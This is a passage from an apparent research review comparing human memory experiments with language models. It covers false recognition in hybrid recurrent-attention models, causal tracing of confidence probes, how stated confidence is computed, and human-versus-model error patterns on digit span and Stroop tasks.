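For Qwen3.5-9B, these rates give a d' of about 3.8 between listed and unrelated words, but only about 0.25 between listed and related words. The recurrent state alone carried information about the list's topic but little about which words were on it. This supports the idea that the intact model has a familiarity signal based on meaning and overrides it by checking the list.

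The experiment isolates how information about the list reaches the question, but attention still works within the question. The result doesn't show what a model with only recurrent layers would remember, because the recurrent state formed while attention was working and may contain information that attention helped to extract. Models built without attention can retrieve some exact items, but these hybrids retrieved none from their recurrent state, perhaps because they learned in training to use the cache for this.

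Removing a store may also break the model, which never had to work without one in training. Three of the four main models accepted few unrelated words, which is evidence against a general habit of saying yes. But Falcon-H1-7B, with only its cache, accepted 60% of the related words and 56% of the unrelated ones, so removing a store can by itself make this model say yes to many words, related or not. Qwen3.5-27B accepted few related words, but it also missed more than half of the words on the list.

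To address this concern, Afendulev and colleagues combined the cache from one text with the recurrent state from another, so that neither store was empty. The answer took its dictionary value from the first text and its language from the second in at least 98% of trials for three of the main models, and in 87% to 89% for Falcon-H1-7B. The results for values and languages are therefore unlikely to be due to breakage, but this experiment doesn't test false recognition. To test that, researchers could combine the cache from a list about sewing with the recurrent state from a list about sleep. If the recurrent state carries familiarity, the model should give "yes" a higher probability for "sleep" than for an unrelated word, even if it answers "no" to both.

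Another test used lists of compound words, such as "sunflower" and "moonlight". Qwen3.5-4B with only its recurrent state accepted as listed 32% of words that recombined parts of the listed words, such as "sunlight". It accepted 18% of words when only the first part was on the list and 5% when only the second was. People make this kind of error too, and it resembles the acceptance of re-paired facts in the fan experiments. But Falcon-H1-7B accepted most unrelated words in this test, and in Qwen3.5-27B one familiar part had as much effect as two.

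Such interventions can also fail without visible signs. Many public versions of hybrid models ignore a restored recurrent state if the program feeds in the question all at once. In one model, the restored state at first had no effect on the output, which could have been mistaken for evidence that the state held no information. Afendulev and colleagues therefore checked each model for this problem before recording results.

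They compare the two stores to explicit memory, in which people consciously recall something, and implicit memory, in which it influences them without conscious recall. The comparison is loose, because people often say they consciously remember the missing word in such lists. The division between memory for exact words and memory for general meaning is a closer parallel. Neither comparison can explain false recognition in an ordinary transformer such as Gemma 2 9B, which has no recurrent state.

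### Where confidence arises

Interventions can also show whether a model's confidence comes from the process that produces its answer or from a separate judgment. Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SCIURus* with eight Llama and Gemma models of 2 to 13 billion parameters. They measured confidence with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's last-layer activations at the end of the question to predict what share of 32 answers would be right.

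They then used causal tracing, as Fu and colleagues did. If answers and confidence depend on the same locations in the network, restoring the original activations at one of them should bring both back to the same degree:

(m restored − m corrupted) / (m clean − m corrupted) = (p restored − p corrupted) / (p clean − p corrupted)

Here m is the probability of the right first token and p is the probe's output. For example, if corruption lowers m from .80 to .10 and p from .70 to .20, a restoration that raises m to .45 should also raise p to .45, since each is then halfway between its corrupted and original values. This rule explained more than 60% of the variation in m for most questions.

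In a second test, Teplica and colleagues switched off one component of the network at a time. In 36 of 38 combinations of model and question set, components that mattered more for accuracy also tended to matter more for the probe. The relationship was modest, explaining a median of 33% of the variation. In 27 combinations, the probe's average output also predicted the damaged model's accuracy better than chance. So when damage made a model less able to answer, this measure of its confidence often fell too.

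Teplica and colleagues conclude that, for factual recall, answers and uncertainty arise largely in the same parts of the network. But their method makes some overlap almost certain. The probe reads the activations from which the model produces the first token of its answer, and it was trained to predict whether that answer would be right. Anything that removes the fact from those activations is therefore likely to change both the answer and the probe's prediction. A useful control would be a probe trained to predict another model's accuracy on the same questions. If that probe depended on the same locations, the overlap would be weak evidence of self-knowledge.

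The overlap was also incomplete. When the question contained the answer, as in "What is the owner of Google Street View?", restoring the word "Google" made the right answer less probable but raised the probe's confidence.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports evidence for a later stage of judgment, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. It examines the confidence that the model states after answering. The researchers altered activations and blocked attention between positions to trace the information behind this confidence. It moved from the tokens of the answer to the position just after them, and then to the point where the model states its confidence. The model had apparently formed the judgment before it had to report it. Fu and colleagues also proposed a separate stage, after tracing yes/no judgments to late layers.

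These findings are compatible because Teplica and colleagues measured confidence before the answer and the newer study measured it afterwards. A model could make an early estimate that depends on retrieving the fact, then judge the finished answer separately. Researchers could connect the findings by using both measures on one model. If the model does both, disrupting retrieval should change the probe's output, the answer and the stated confidence, while disrupting the position just after the answer should change only the stated confidence.

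The activations after the answer also explained variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not. The researchers take this as a sign that the model evaluates the quality of its answer. But this extra variation doesn't necessarily make confidence more accurate. In the 51 models that Hou and colleagues tested without written reasoning, stated confidence correlated only weakly with token probability (median .16), so token probability left much of the variation in confidence unexplained. Yet stated confidence was clearly worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. The question for Gemma is whether the stored judgment predicts correctness better than token probability alone.

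### Similar scores, different errors

Some comparisons that cover many tasks show how an average score can mislead. In *CogBattery*, 21 models reliably told listed words from unlisted ones, and their false recognition was close to people's. They accepted unlisted words related to the list about 40 percentage points more often than unrelated ones, compared with 46 points for people. Models overall seemed less prone to false recognition than people, accepting 45% of the related unlisted words compared with 77%, but many of them could barely do the task.

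In the Stroop task, by contrast, conflict between the colour and the word lowered accuracy from 98% to 93% in people and from 93% to 56% in models. In conflict trials, models answered with the word they should have ignored 38% of the time, compared with 4% for people. The effect of conflict was much closer to the human one in the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters.

Across the 13 tasks, however, larger models were not consistently closer to the human average. On seven tasks, more than 70% of the models were over one standard deviation away from it.

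Hou and colleagues also tested whether scores on the same tasks correlate in people and in models. People who did well at repeating digits (digit span) also tended to do well on n-back, with a correlation of .32, but in models the correlation was only .08. Digit span and Stroop scores correlated at .44 in models and .06 in people. Psychologists group such tasks by the ability they are meant to measure, such as working memory. These groupings did not reliably help predict the scores of new model families, and about 15% of random groupings of the same sizes did at least as well.

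This is weaker evidence of different mechanisms than it may seem. The correlations among models reflect how models differ from one another, which depends heavily on model size. People differ from one another in other ways, so their correlations could be different even if a person and a model worked the same way. In the largest comparison, the overall difference in grouping between people and models could also have been due to chance.

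Wang and colleagues found that models made different mistakes from people, even when telling the models about limited memory, or making them answer from notes, brought their digit scores closer to people's. Of the wrong answers from models told about limited memory, 87% had the right number of digits, compared with 55% of people's wrong answers. These models often repeated the whole sequence with one or two digits changed in the middle, which people rarely do. Models working from notes tended to leave off the end of the sequence.

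The difference also appears in how errors cluster. After one wrong digit, people got the next one wrong 71% of the time, compared with 56% for the models told about limited memory and 94% for those working from notes. Two systems could therefore have the same average digit span and still forget in different ways.

Wang and colleagues also showed GPT-5.4 the full results of five real participants. These examples made its scores more human-like when they came from the same task, but not when they came from a different memory task. The model seems to have copied the pattern of the examples instead of adopting a general limit on its memory.

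For some purposes, a rough match may be enough. In a further experiment, 100 people read fictional biographies in several versions, some with repeated facts and some with distracting details, and then answered questions from memory. For pairs of these texts, Wang and colleagues tested whether a model did better on the same text as people did. The best model, Llama 3 8B working from notes, agreed with people on about 65% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. That is some help in choosing a text for students, although it doesn't show that the model forgets as students do.

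### Advantages over benchmarks and internal probes

An ordinary benchmark combines the results of many questions into one score. If a model gets 80% on questions about long documents, the score doesn't show whether it missed the rest because the documents were long, because many facts shared a name, or because old values competed with new ones. A memory experiment can change one of these factors and hold the others constant, as Cao and colleagues did when they raised the fan without lengthening the list.

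Probes and interventions show more about the inside of a model than behavioural tests do, but they require its weights. A behavioural test shows what the model does with its information. The methods work well together because a researcher can find an effect in a closed model, reproduce it in an open one, and intervene there to look for the cause. Concluding that the effect has the same cause in the closed model is again an inference from similar behaviour, so it needs the same checks.

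To run a behavioural experiment, researchers only need to send a model text and read its answers, along with token probabilities where the company supplies them. Outside researchers can therefore test the closed chatbots that many people use, and repeat the tests whenever a company replaces a model, even if it publishes nothing about how the new one works.
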